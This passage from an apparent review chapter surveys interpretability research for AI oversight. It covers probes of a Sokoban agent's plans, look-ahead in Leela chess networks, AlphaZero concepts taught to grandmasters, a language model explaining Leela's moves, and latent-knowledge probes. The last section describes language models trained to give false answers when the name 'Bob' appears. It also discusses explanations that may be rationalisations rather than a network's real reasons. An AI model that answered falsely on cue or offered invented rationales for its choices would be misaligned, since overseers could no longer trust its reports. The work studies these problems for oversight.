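| Next box push | 3 by 3 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Agent's next arrival | 1 | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's next arrival | 3 by 3 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

A probe with 160 weights cannot solve a Sokoban level, so the agent must have worked out most of the solution. The comparison with the board is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that sees one square of the board has no information about where the other boxes are, whereas the agent's memory for that square already includes information from the rest of the board. A good Sokoban player could work out a solution from the whole board, but could not tell which of several solutions this agent will use.

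Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves ("left, left, up, right"). They trained larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a whole layer of its memory. These did only a little better than probes that read the board. An overseer who had tried only these probes might have concluded that the agent had no plan, even though probes for information about squares give clear results on the same memory.

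### How the plan takes shape

Bush and colleagues could watch plans develop because the probes can read the memory after every tick. In their examples, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. This method, called bidirectional search, can take much less computation than searching from one end. The number of possible paths multiplies with every step, so two short searches cover far fewer paths than one long one.

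The agent changed some plans when they turned out not to work. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from next. Within a few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced the short one in the agent's memory. In other levels, the agent swapped which box would go to which target, or found a new route after the experimenters added a wall.

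These examples are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues chose them, many from levels they had built to make plans easy to see. They use the comparison with bidirectional search to describe what the plans look like. A firmer result comes from 1,000 levels in which they made the agent wait for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the map in its memory became a steadily better prediction of what it went on to do.

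Waiting also helped the agent solve more levels in two harder sets of 1,000 each. But a one-layer version of the agent that did nine ticks per move solved only 0.8 per cent more medium-difficulty levels after waiting. Bush and colleagues compared snapshots of the main agent from early in training and found that those with more readable plans also gained more from waiting. Plan readability and the gain from waiting both tend to increase during training, so some correlation would have appeared even if they were unrelated.

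### Changing the plan

None of this proves that the agent uses the map to choose its next move. The map could be like a car's speedometer, which shows the speed without affecting it. Researchers can test this by changing the map and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

A probe makes this easy, because it assigns each direction a list of 32 weights, which one can treat as a direction in the space of activations. If $g$ is the agent's memory for a square and $w_k$ the probe's weights for the answer $k$, the intervention is

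$$g' = g + w_k.$$

This pushes the memory towards "a box will leave this square to the right", say, or "never".

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to a single square on the long one, and counted how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. In some levels the agent had to take a longer walk, and in others it had to push a box the long way round. There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

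| Layer changed | Longer walk | Random vectors | Longer push | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results for the longer walk varied greatly from one set to the next. Even a meaningless disturbance can apparently divert the agent from the short route, but the probes' vectors diverted it far more reliably.

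Bush and colleagues marked just one square of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest. In the examples they show, the probes then decoded a complete new route from the agent's memory. This is what one would expect if the intervention had altered a plan, rather than only making the agent avoid certain squares.

Richens and colleagues object more generally to using interventions as proof of a world model. They argue that expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone alters its representation of the world already assumes that it has a causal model, so the reasoning risks being circular. This is a fair warning about large claims, but Bush and colleagues' result supports a smaller one, that these particular numbers help determine which way the agent goes. Their experiment could easily have failed to show this.

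The same probes detected plans in a Sokoban network of another design and preliminary signs of plans in a simple version of Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) have since further studied the mechanism behind planning in Sokoban. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised 2026) cites their study and Bush and colleagues' work as showing that the circuits researchers have identified affect a network's output.

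### How Leela learns chess

Sandmann and colleagues study a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Like the Sokoban agent, it keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. Its two outputs are a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head, which predicts who will win.

In normal use, Leela combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out lines of play on an internal board. The search concentrates on lines that the policy head suggests or that lead to positions the value head rates highly. Leela then plays the move the search examined most. During training, Leela plays against itself using the same search. The policy head learns to predict how often the search examined each move, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game.

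In experiments on look-ahead, researchers switch off the search. The network receives one position, processes it in a single pass through its 15 layers, and plays the move with the highest probability. It never receives a future position, so any look-ahead must happen within that pass.

### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that the network in the chess engine Leela plans ahead. According to Sandmann and colleagues, who repeated the experiments, the test positions are puzzles with one clearly best line of play, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. Jenner's group chose puzzles that Leela's network solved but that were hard for a weaker network, to exclude those that simple habits could solve.

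Researchers tested a chess network for look-ahead by activation patching. They altered the board slightly, perhaps by removing one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on both boards, copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the odds of the winning move fell. In the middle layers, one of the squares that mattered most was the one where the player's follow-up move would land. That square matters because of a move the player will make only after the opponent replies, even if nothing is happening there yet.

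The information then travels to the square of the first move through an attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares. For each position, the head computes a table of 64 by 64 weights that determine how much each square receives from every other square. When Jenner's group set just one of these 4,096 weights to zero, the one linking the follow-up's square to the first move's, the odds of the winning move fell far more than one would expect from such a small change. The group also trained probes to predict the follow-up from the network's activations. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated this experiment, their probes reached about 90 per cent accuracy on puzzles that the network solves.

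Together, the probe and the deleted weight give stronger evidence than a probe alone could, because they support both of Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge. The probe indicates that the network tracks the follow-up, and the effect of deleting the weight indicates that this tracking helps it find the winning move.

### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested for look-ahead further into a line, at the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth). Patching the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since probes predicted its square poorly, though still better than they did from a network with random weights.

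The amount of look-ahead Cruz found depended heavily on the pattern of the moves. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player followed up on a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect, so an overseer who monitored only that head would learn little about many other positions. The capture pattern also gave the strongest effects later in a line, which suggests that the network handles near and distant moves in similar ways.

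The results for the opponent's moves show why both probing and patching are needed. Probes could recover information about where the opponent would move, but patching showed no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle when the opponent's move went to a different square from the other moves. The network may carry this information without using it, or it may use it in a form spread over many squares, which patching one square at a time would miss. An intervention that has no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use a fact.

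Cruz also collected 609 puzzles for studying alternative lines. When changes to the board spoiled squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other. A network that had considered both lines would do this, but so might one that started again from the altered position. Cruz concludes from this and other evidence that the network considers several lines at once.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

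Sandmann and colleagues showed that researchers who have found the look-ahead still cannot tell what the network will play. Their method, the logit lens, passes the activations from an earlier layer to the policy head while switching off what the later layers would have added. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

The early layers play badly and favor captures and checks. Playing strength then rises slowly before jumping in the last few layers. In a tournament between the layers, the next-to-last layer had an Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) of 1,670, and the full network had 2,268. Yet in many puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move and the full network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner's group, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles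 that the network solved.

In 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, about half of those within two moves.

Sandmann and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against the possibility that the earlier layers were right by luck. With so many layers, one will sometimes hit on the solution by chance, and a layer that favours captures will do well on puzzles where the solution is usually a capture. To guard against this, they kept only puzzles in which the network, once someone had played the first move for it, gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention step, so it disappeared only in the final stage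 of the last layer.

They also repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found a similar pattern to that in solved ones, with smaller effects. Probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy. In one mate-in-two puzzle, zeroing the single attention weight cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Among puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and had the right move ranked first in the next-to-last layer, zeroing the weight displaced that move from first place in 29.9 per cent. In these puzzles at least, the earlier choice was not due to chance. In the others, it may have depended on other heads or on simpler heuristics.

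### What overrides the solution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, to score moves on factors such as king safety and the opponent's threats. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured cautious ones.

To test whether this caution caused the mistakes, the researchers steered the network by adding a vector to its activations that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering at the next-to-last layer raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. At the best setting, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. Steering also recovered 71.7 per cent of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

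The steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it does more than bring back discarded solutions. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive would help with many puzzles whether or not it had already found the answer. The experiment shows that caution contributes to the failures, but the 71.7 per cent probably includes some moves that the network found only because the steering made it more aggressive. Sandmann and colleagues concede that they cannot say exactly how the network implements its caution. They found forgotten puzzles in several networks but ran their causal tests on only one.

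Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, and the correct move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution, so the reward does not explain the forgetting. The researchers think a habit that works well in ordinary games carried over to rare positions where it does harm.

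This means an overseer cannot reliably tell from an agent's actions what it has worked out. When Leela misses a mate in two in the forgotten puzzles, it has often found the mate, but an overseer who sees only the moves cannot distinguish this from overlooking it.

Reading the activations would help only if the overseer knew which layer to use. Sandmann and colleagues could identify forgotten puzzles because they already had the solutions. An overseer who always used the next-to-last layer would recover many of the correct moves in these puzzles but get far more wrong elsewhere, since that layer is some 600 Elo points weaker than the full network. The value head is a better guide, because in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the one after the network's move. Without the solution, the overseer would have to try every legal move and compare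 the ratings, which is a search one move deep.

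## Teaching AlphaZero's and Leela's chess knowledge to grandmasters and to a language model

Experimenters used probes on the Sokoban and chess networks to find facts they could already name, such as where the next box would go. Nobody can train such a probe for an idea that no chess player has had, yet those are the ideas an overseer would most need to learn from an agent that plays better than any human. Chess is a good place to look for them because programs have beaten the best players for decades, and anyone with a strong engine can check whether a surprising move works.

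### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is modelled, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it had nevertheless learned concepts that people use. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8's formulas and wrote code for others, such as whether a player still has both bishops, so a program could label 100,000 positions from human games without anyone judging them. They trained a linear probe for each concept at every depth of the network, and repeated this with versions saved during a million training steps.

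The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), reports that many concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps. Before then, many probes did badly at every depth. The researchers also fitted a simple formula to AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material, the total value of the pieces, mattered first, while king safety and mobility mattered much only from about 32,000 steps. The fitted piece values ended up close to those that beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between the saved versions before he had seen these results, and he too thought the network had learned the value of the pieces first and king safety later.

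So a network can learn human concepts without human examples. But the probes' accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, which means the later layers were doing something the list of concepts did not cover. When McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to split the activations into recurring patterns, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

Some concepts became harder to read as AlphaZero improved. Its representation of threats grew more like Stockfish's, then less. The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score point to one likely reason. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White too highly, Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search will play the exchange out, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to account for it. The probe's "error" was therefore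 probably something useful that the network had computed. Scoring a network against human definitions penalizes it in such cases.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline with depth in a chess transformer that had not learned by self-play. Probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since layers close to the output may discard information no longer needed to choose a move. The probes also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Lomasov and colleagues report a drop of 10 to 20 per cent and attribute it to memorised patterns,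 but their table shows drops of between 1 and 12 percentage points, measured on only 240 new positions.

### Finding a concept without naming it

To find ideas that were not on anyone's list, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started from AlphaZero's choices. When its search settles on one line of play and rejects another, there may be a reason, and they assume that the reason corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line and $z_t^-$ those at the same point in the rejected line. The concept vector $v$ is the solution of

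$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the line and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Making this sum small leaves most entries at zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so a working version must also demand some margin.) The problem is convex, which means that a solver cannot get stuck on an answer that is only locally best.

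In a network with two activations, the chosen line might produce (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the rejected line produces (1, 2) and then (2, 1). The vector (1, 0) gives the chosen line the higher score at both steps, but (0, 1) fails at the first step, where it scores the chosen line 1 and the rejected line 2. The first activation may therefore represent what made the chosen line attractive. If AlphaZero chose a line to prevent something, the vector for what it prevented must instead give the rejected line the higher score.

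A layer of AlphaZero has up to 16,384 activations, so many solutions can satisfy a few dozen inequalities by accident. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They also skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, and used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

The first test of the general method covered only known concepts with human labels. Vectors for the presence of particular pieces satisfied the inequalities in about 99 per cent of new cases, and vectors for Stockfish's concepts did so in about three quarters. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along a vector could also improve its results on puzzles about that vector's concept, so at least some of these vectors represent something the network uses.

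### Two filters

Each new vector had to pass two tests, the first of which was whether another network could learn from it. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes how the researchers collected "prototypes", positions in which the same vector again separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes to match the finished version's move probabilities and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another network on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

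Pupils learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. But pupils who studied prototypes also improved more on random positions than pupils who studied random positions, so some of the gain must have come from the prototypes being better chess lessons in general. Requiring that some pupil be sufficiently ignorant of each concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

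The second test was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and as many from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. In one of the late layers, the human positions spanned 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's spanned 8,269, about 5 per cent more. They then asked which set of directions could rebuild the concept vector more accurately:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\|^2.$$

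Here the $u_i$ are basis directions taken from each set of games, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the best-fitting amounts of each. A vector passed if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ tried. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

The novelty score measures which positions occur in human games, and that is only a rough guide to what people know. An idea could score as new even though grandmasters understand it, if they rarely get to use it because their opponents understand it too.

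### Four grandmasters

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the results do not identify them individually. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four after it. In the lesson they saw the first set of puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's calculations. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

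| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four grandmasters improved, although the fourth found only one more move than before. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is some evidence of improvement but much less than the published standard error would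 give.

Unlike the pupil networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group. Nobody gave similar players AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions, or just a second set of puzzles. After a dozen examples in which the obvious move was wrong, a strong player might start to look for quiet, odd-looking moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and think players this strong are less susceptible to it than weaker ones, but they cannot say how much it contributed. Puzzles also differ in difficulty, and with only four per concept, one easy puzzle changes the score by 25 percentage points. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

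Matching AlphaZero also differs slightly from playing well. In one drawn position, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves preserved the draw while giving the opponent chances to make a mistake. AlphaZero had learned to choose moves as if the opponent would reply perfectly, so it had no reason to prefer those moves. A player who learned this habit from AlphaZero would probably win fewer games against people.

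### Why AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1

In one of the puzzles, White's queen and rooks point at Black's weakened king on the right-hand side of the board. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). The grandmaster who worked on the puzzle chose this move and thought it was the only way for White to equalise. AlphaZero instead played Qc1, which moves the queen back to the first rank.

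The reason is that the attack cannot break through. From c1 the queen can go to c4, on the other side of the board, and in one variation it then captures on c6. In AlphaZero's main line, given in the preprint by Schut and colleagues, White spends the next few moves bringing a rook to c2 and a bishop to a4, where it also attacks c6. The bishop captures there on the seventh move, and Black's queen takes it. White's knight then moves from c5 to b3, attacking a black rook and opening the line from White's rook on c2 to Black's queen. AlphaZero evaluates the position as better for White.

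Regrouping the pieces, switching to the other wing and attacking two things at once are all familiar to a good player. They are hard to think of here, when Black's king looks so vulnerable and the plan gives Black plenty of time to respond. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres across the whole board and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. Nobody could find Qc1 from the label alone, since the label also fits thousands of bad moves.

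In a similar puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, but AlphaZero first attacked from g5, which provoked a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, and stands better afterward but would be lost if the pawn weren't on h6. The grandmaster saw the point of the extra bishop move after reading the calculations.

It is harder to say whether any of this is knowledge for which people have no concept. The grandmasters called some ideas "something new" and "not natural", but they could follow them and comment on them in ordinary chess language. For the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre, Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the example puzzles have in common. AlphaZero may have a single idea that human players lack, or the vector may combine several familiar ideas that happened to satisfy the same inequalities.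 One player improved from none to two out of four puzzles, which fits either explanation. Asking players to identify new positions that belong to the same concept would be a better test.

The search also had little chance of finding the most foreign kind of knowledge. It considered only concepts that lie along a single direction in the activations and that another version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so it would have missed or discarded any others. The severe form of ontology mismatch therefore remains untested, even in chess.

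### A language model that reads Leela's layers

Grandmasters learned from moves, without any explanation in words. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tried to get explanations as well. They connected a 15-layer version of Leela, with 240 million weights, to SmolLM3-3B, a general language model with 3 billion weights and little or no chess training, and called the combined model QUEEN.

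The connection is cross-attention. As the language model writes, it works out at each word how much attention to give Leela's activations for each square, and adds the weighted mix to its own:

$$d' = d + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(dW_Q)(eW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right) eW_V.$$

In this formula, $d$ stands for the language model's activations, $e$ for Leela's, and $m$ for the length of the vectors being compared. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned. Because $\alpha$ starts at zero, the language model receives nothing from Leela at first, and the connection takes effect gradually during training. QUEEN has 16 of these links spread across its depth, so it can use activations from Leela's early layers as well as the last one.

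Training had three stages. The first changed only the links and some new symbols for squares and pieces. Programs generated questions with checkable answers, starting with "What piece is on this square?" and ending with questions about captures and checks after up to eight more moves. QUEEN's accuracy on new questions was above 99.9 per cent for piece positions and 96 per cent for the hardest kind. In the second stage, QUEEN learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger language model.

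The third stage made QUEEN a strong player. QUEEN proposed three moves in a position and analysed the board after each. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combined the three analyses into one, with instructions to add nothing of its own. Stockfish filtered out results that led to worse moves, and sometimes supplied a good move when all three of QUEEN's were bad. QUEEN then trained on the combined text so that it could write such an analysis directly, without first looking a move ahead. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697.

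The table compares QUEEN with language models that had only a text description of the position. The ratings come from 32 games each, on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2,730. The second column gives the percentage of puzzles in which the whole predicted line was free of serious mistakes. The last is a score from 1 to 5 for how well the explanations used chess ideas such as forks and pins:

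| Model | Rating | Lines without mistakes | Use of chess ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2,697 | 68.8 | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2,201 | 66.9 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2,071 | 65.1 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1,822 | 35.6 | 2.94 |

QUEEN is the best player of the four but gives the worst explanations. Its lead over the two strongest text-only models is also much smaller on whole lines than in games.

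Two further tests, both run after the second stage, show that to do well the language model needed Leela's activations and training in how to read them. A version that received the board as text, without Leela, chose an acceptable first move in 9.7 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 73.9 per cent for the full model. A version that had Leela's activations but skipped the first stage's questions did so in 1.3 per cent. QUEEN still plays less well than Leela, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

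### Leela's reasons or a commentator's?

GPT-5.6-Sol judged the explanations, though it had also written QUEEN's first examples and was one of the models being compared. It received the position, Stockfish's three best lines and the explanation, and checked for illegal moves, blunders and false claims about tactics such as forks and pins. It had no information about what Leela had computed, so a high score means that a well-informed commentator might have written the explanation, but doesn't show that it describes why Leela prefers the move.

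QUEEN's training has the same limitation. The style and vocabulary came from GPT-5.6-Sol, and Stockfish determined which moves were acceptable. Neither the reward nor the filter ever compared an explanation with Leela's activations. This is close to the training that produces a human simulator, except that the simulated expert is a chess program combined with a language model that writes the explanations.

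Bhaskar and colleagues considered whether QUEEN might copy Leela's move and invent a reason afterwards. They took 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value and found that QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 per cent of them. In 14.7 per cent, its move was not among Leela's top five. They see this as a good sign because it suggests that QUEEN uses Leela's knowledge to choose its own moves. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to oversee Leela, because when QUEEN recommends a different move, its explanation cannot be Leela's reason for the move Leela would have played.

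Two versions of QUEEN can recommend the same move for different reasons. The researchers trained a second version whose first examples came from templates based on Stockfish's old formulas, with no text from GPT-5.6-Sol. In one sample position, both versions recommend moving the queen to c2. The original's explanation is that this prepares to connect the rooks, and its next move for White puts a rook on the d-file. The second version's explanation lists as an advantage that the rook does not have to commit to the d-file yet. Leela's activations were identical for both, so the difference must come from how the two versions were trained. The original's explanation also wrongly describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, when black's knights start on b8 and g8.

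QUEEN's text may still reflect some of what Leela knows. Without Leela, QUEEN could hardly play, and its answers about the board show that it reads some of Leela's activations very accurately. But QUEEN learned to use those activations to write good chess commentary. Its training gives no reason to expect its explanations to reflect Leela's own computation rather than what McGrath and colleagues, in their preprint, called "some alternative rationalisation".

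Researchers could tell them apart by looking in QUEEN's copy of Leela for a counterpart of the attention weight that links a follow-up move to the first move, setting it to zero, and checking whether the explanation still includes the follow-up. The puzzles in which Leela finds a checkmate and then discards it would be a harder test. A commentator would report the checkmate or miss it, but only a reader of Leela's reasons could report that the network had found it and chosen a safer move.

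## Language models that answer falsely on cue, and measurements that can be tampered with

Nobody can check whether QUEEN gives Leela's real reasons, because nobody has an independent record of them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model to give wrong answers on cue to questions it can answer correctly, so that they know what a good probe of its activations should find. Language models are convenient for this because they answer in words, which makes it easy to see where a probe disagrees with the model's answer.

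### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues built 96 models that answer falsely on cue. They took eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob.

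Bob's mistakes follow fixed rules. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 27 + 31 = 68 true and 27 + 31 = 58 false. He puts a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. An overseer can't recover the truth by reversing Bob's answers, because he is sometimes right. He is right about Tokyo, which is both north and east, but wrong about New York, which is north and west.

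Each data set also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or how few people live in a city. The most important test is whether a probe trained on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in them, works on the hardest quarter, with Bob's. This imitates the situation of the SmartVault's owners, who can label only the cases they understand.

In Alice's prompts the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either the truth or the model's output, much as clean labels fit both reporters in the vault example. In Bob's prompts the two answers differ, so the experimenters can see which one the probe learned to predict.

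### How much the probes recovered

All the probes were linear and read one layer at a time. Some computed $w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. Others set $w$ to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. The most accurate kind used a contrast pair, which is two versions of the same question, each with a different possible answer added, and read the activations for both.

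The choice of layer mattered a good deal. Early layers gave little information, and probes on late layers sometimes reproduced Bob's mistakes, as the model's output did. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95 per cent of the best layer's improvement over guessing on questions like those the probes were trained on. An overseer could apply this rule because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers for Bob's prompts.

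Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The lower baseline was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from his own prompts, which scored 0.53 at telling true from false on his hard questions. The upper baseline was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, recovering 75 per cent of the gap between the baselines (calculated from the unrounded scores). When only the name changed and the questions were no harder than in training, the best probe recovered 89 per cent.

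Results varied widely around the average. In the main test, the best probe recovered 92 per cent of the gap for hemispheres and for reviews, but 49 per cent for subtraction and 40 per cent for science questions. For book authorship, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64, so the percentage of the gap recovered is meaningless.

A probe trained directly on Bob's prompts with the correct answers scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for a probe trained the same way on Alice's. Learning to give wrong answers had therefore barely removed information about the correct ones from the activations, and the transferred probes fell short mostly because they failed to decode it.

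Mallen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and then applying them to Alice's prompts. These probes kept to Bob's rules and did not switch to the model's output either. So a probe whose answers don't depend on the model's output may be tracking either the truth or a mistake that the network represents just as consistently.

More generally, latent knowledge may be easier to read in quirky models than in other systems. Fine-tuning trained quirky models to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, which probably helped keep the truth in a form that a linear probe can read. A warehouse robot, by contrast, is not trained to report whether a shelf will fall.

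The results extend beyond one type of network. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with the language model Mamba. Like the agents in the simulated rooms, Mamba carries a compressed memory forward, in its case from word to word. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions scored above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones, as they did in a comparable model with the usual transformer design. All of these models are small and old by current standards, although in the original experiments the share recovered rose with the underlying model's ability.

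### Looking for truth without labels

Supervised probes need correct answers to at least the easy questions. A year before the quirky models, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that either a statement or its denial must be true, but not both.

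Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers run the model on the question once with "Yes" attached and once with "No", and record the activations each time. From these they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions and all the "No" versions respectively, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe then outputs $p^+$, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and $p^-$, the same for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

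$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second punishes a probe that avoids commitment by answering 0.5 to everything. Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
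| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that calls every true statement false has the same loss as one that gets everything right. Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe and reported the more accurate one. This requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose without them.

Across five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after a correction for models that favoured one answer, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. CCS's improvement over the models' answers was therefore about a quarter of that achieved by the labelled probes. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions and wrong answers. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4 to 70.9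 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A lie detector should stay accurate in this way, but the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so the result depends on a single model.

### Other features fit the same loss

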